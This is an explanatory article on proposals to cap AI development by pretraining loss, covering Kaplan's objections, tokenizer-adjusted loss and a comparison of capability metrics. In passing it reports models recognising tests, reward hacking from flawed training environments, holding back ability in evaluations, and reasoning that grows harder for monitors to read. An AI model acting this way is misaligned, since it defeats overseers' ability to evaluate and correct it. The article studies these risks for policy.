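A limit on pretraining loss would not need this kind of adjustment, because it would treat a model with a loss of 0.70 the same way even if a better algorithm let the developer train it with a sixth of the compute. Pachocki proposed such limits when he published OpenAI's losses in November 2026. Developers would agree on common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and would not cross them until they had reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

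His example of a milestone was a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of bad intent in the reasoning a model writes before it answers. He expects such monitoring to become less reliable as loss falls, and models to get better at recognising when they are being tested.

The OpenAI chief scientist's main argument is that new and surprising abilities come mostly from better prediction of text. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *OpenAI chief scientist proposes perplexity as a way to limit AI development* that he links GPT-4's loss to the point where writing out reasoning became productive, and losses below 0.8 to major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics. A falling loss could warn of an ability that nobody has thought to write a benchmark for. Loss has also stayed informative while benchmarks became too easy, and a developer can measure it before reinforcement learning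 begins.

However, the warning would be vague. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki does not know what will appear between 0.68 and 0.70. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be or when it should start.

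Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, list four difficulties that Pachocki acknowledged. Losses are hard to compare between laboratories, don't correspond to any particular danger that a developer could test for and act on, and don't reflect progress made outside pretraining. Also, nobody knows the lowest loss that any model could reach on a given text, so nobody can say how much room for improvement is left below a limit.

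The comparison problem is the easiest to fix. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's tokenizer splits text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Each token is then easier to predict, so Anthropic's models would seem closer to a fixed limit than they are. The remedy is to divide the total loss by the number of characters:

loss per character = loss per token × number of tokens / number of characters

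Suppose one model splits a 4,000-character passage into 1,000 tokens with an average loss of 0.8 per token, and another splits it into 1,600 tokens with an average loss of 0.5. Dividing each model's total loss by the number of characters gives 0.2 per character for both. In reply to Davidmanheim's criticism, OpenAI staff said that this kind of adjustment would not be difficult. The laboratories would also need a shared test text that none of them had trained on, which Larsen and colleagues think a third party could provide fairly easily.

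### Kaplan's three objections

Kaplan agreed that laboratories should pace development and called loss an excellent research tool, but he argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

His first objection is that loss doesn't capture the gains from reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but is less capable, so a limit set between their losses would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3. Ivanov concludes from the fixed-perplexity study of open-weight models that a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress, if the result carries over to closed models. Larsen and colleagues would therefore keep the cap and add other limits. But they think today's pretrained models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build more capable systems without breaking the cap.

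Second, a developer could easily make the loss look worse without weakening the finished model. According to 机器之心, Kaplan's examples include changing how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, adding a second training objective, and switching to an objective other than next-token prediction. Customers don't pay for low pretraining loss, so a developer loses nothing by raising it. To lower its score on a capability index, the developer would have to sell a worse product or misreport the results, and an auditor is more likely to catch that.

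Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It could still be extremely capable, but it gives a probability of zero to any token containing that letter. The negative logarithm of zero is infinite, so one such token in the test text makes the loss infinite. An auditor would notice this at once, but subtler changes would be harder to judge, because a developer might have a legitimate reason for a new tokenizer or training objective. Larsen and colleagues suggest letting auditors read the training code and data, and briefly train the model further to bring out any ability the developer had suppressed.

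His third objection is that a cap on pretraining would push laboratories to rely more on reinforcement learning, which he considers more dangerous. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a scoring mistake in one of them can teach a model to pursue the score instead of the intended goal. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that Anthropic has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents.

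As evidence that better pretraining makes models safer, Kaplan published misalignment scores from automated audits of four Claude models that went through post-training together. Lower scores are better:

| Model, from smallest to largest | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

The scores fall steadily, but they are weak evidence for the claim. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary, and Fable 5.2 may have behaved better because it was the model most aware that it was being tested. The comparison also doesn't vary the amount of reinforcement learning, so it can't show that more of it would make a given model worse.

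However, OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more without writing out their reasoning, which leaves monitors less to read. It also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning had become somewhat less legible. Kaplan accepts this but expects monitoring models to improve along with the models they monitor.

### Whether loss improves on compute

All three objections are to using loss alone, and two of them apply to compute as well. A compute limit can also give developers a reason to look for gains elsewhere, and distillation lets them move some of the compute outside the official total. Compute does better on the first objection because the AI Act and SB 53 both count compute used after pretraining. Heavy reinforcement learning therefore brings a model closer to the legal threshold but leaves its pretraining loss unchanged.

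Loss reflects improvements in algorithms and data better than compute does, and these have mattered more in recent years. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally and quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, considers loss a much better basis for limits than compute because much of the acceleration in AI research seems to come from using compute more efficiently. Kaplan, the main critic of loss-based limits, agrees that pretraining loss now reflects a model's capability far better than total training compute, the measure that existing laws use.

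A lower loss does not always mean a better model, even on the text used to measure it. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* proves that loss can be unsuitable for choosing between models. For example, suppose one model gives the correct token a probability of 0.6 every time, so its first choice is always right, and its loss is 0.51. Another gives the correct token a probability of 0.95 in nine cases out of ten and 0.3 in the tenth, where it prefers a wrong token. Its loss is only 0.17, even though it is less accurate. A small difference in loss is weak evidence for which of two models is more accurate, though this doesn't show that OpenAI's series ranks its models wrongly.

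Larsen and colleagues worry more that, under a limit, researchers would keep finding better algorithms that their companies could not use in a new frontier model. If someone stole those methods, or a company abandoned the agreement, capability could jump towards the level it would have reached without the limit. They still think the limit would be worthwhile because it would provide more time, but they would prefer one that also restrained research into algorithms.

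Kaplan proposes keeping loss as an early warning while also tracking capability after all training is complete, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Independent evaluators working inside the laboratories would test unreleased models, and Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to allow this. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, similarly thinks that the share of development work done by AI and the quality of monitoring deserve at least as much attention as model performance. Neither AI's share of the work nor the quality of monitoring has an agreed unit yet, so both would be harder to write into law than a number of FLOP.

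### Comparing the measures

| Measure | What it captures | What it misses | When a developer knows it | How a developer could game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | Memory needed, room for facts | Training length, data, algorithms, reasoning | Before training | Train a smaller model for longer, or distil a larger one |
| Context window | Text accepted in one request | How well the model uses that text | When planning the model; confirmed late in training | Extend it cheaply, or stay under a limit and use summaries |
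| Training compute | Size and training length together | Better algorithms and data, inference compute | Roughly before training, exactly afterwards | Leave out synthetic data or a teacher model's training |
| Pretraining loss | Combined effect of size, data and algorithms in pretraining | Reinforcement learning, reasoning, tools | After pretraining; predictable from smaller runs | Change the objective, tokenizer or learning rate |
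| Epoch Capabilities Index | Performance of the finished model on many benchmarks | Abilities that no benchmark covers | After testing | Train for the benchmarks, or hold back ability in tests |
| Time horizon | Length of task a model can complete, mostly in software | Work that is hard to score, high reliability | After testing | Train for similar tasks, or restrict tools and reasoning in tests |

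The last two measures are closest to what people want to know, but they take the longest to obtain and depend on a supply of suitable tests. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes how a benchmark stops distinguishing between models as their scores rise. On MMLU, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can hardly score above 93% legitimately. Frontier models have scored between 88% and 93% since 2024, and differences that small may be noise.

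An index such as the ECI can add new benchmarks as old ones stop being useful, but its scores still have wide margins of error. Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154.0, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. That range covers about half a year of progress at the recent rate of 14 points a year. If a law set a threshold at 155, regulators could not say with confidence whether the model had passed it.

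METR's time horizon had a similar problem in early 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 could do some of the hardest tasks in the set, so few tasks were left that could show the limit of its ability, and METR's interval for its time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed the central estimate from about 14 hours to 8 or 20. METR has since introduced harder tasks, but they are expensive to calibrate. At METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour, timing one person on a 160-hour task costs $8,000, and few experienced programmers can take a month away from their jobs to do it.

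The choice of tasks also affects the trend. Epoch AI looked for an acceleration in four capability measures and did not find one in the measure based on WeirdML V2, which gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Progress there may not have sped up because recent reinforcement learning has concentrated on other settings. If the ECI and the time horizon both rely heavily on the kinds of task that developers train for, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

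Parameter count requires no testing, because a developer chooses it before training begins. A regulator acting before training can't ask for a benchmark score, but can ask for the planned parameter count, the planned compute, and the loss the developer predicts for the full model based on smaller runs.
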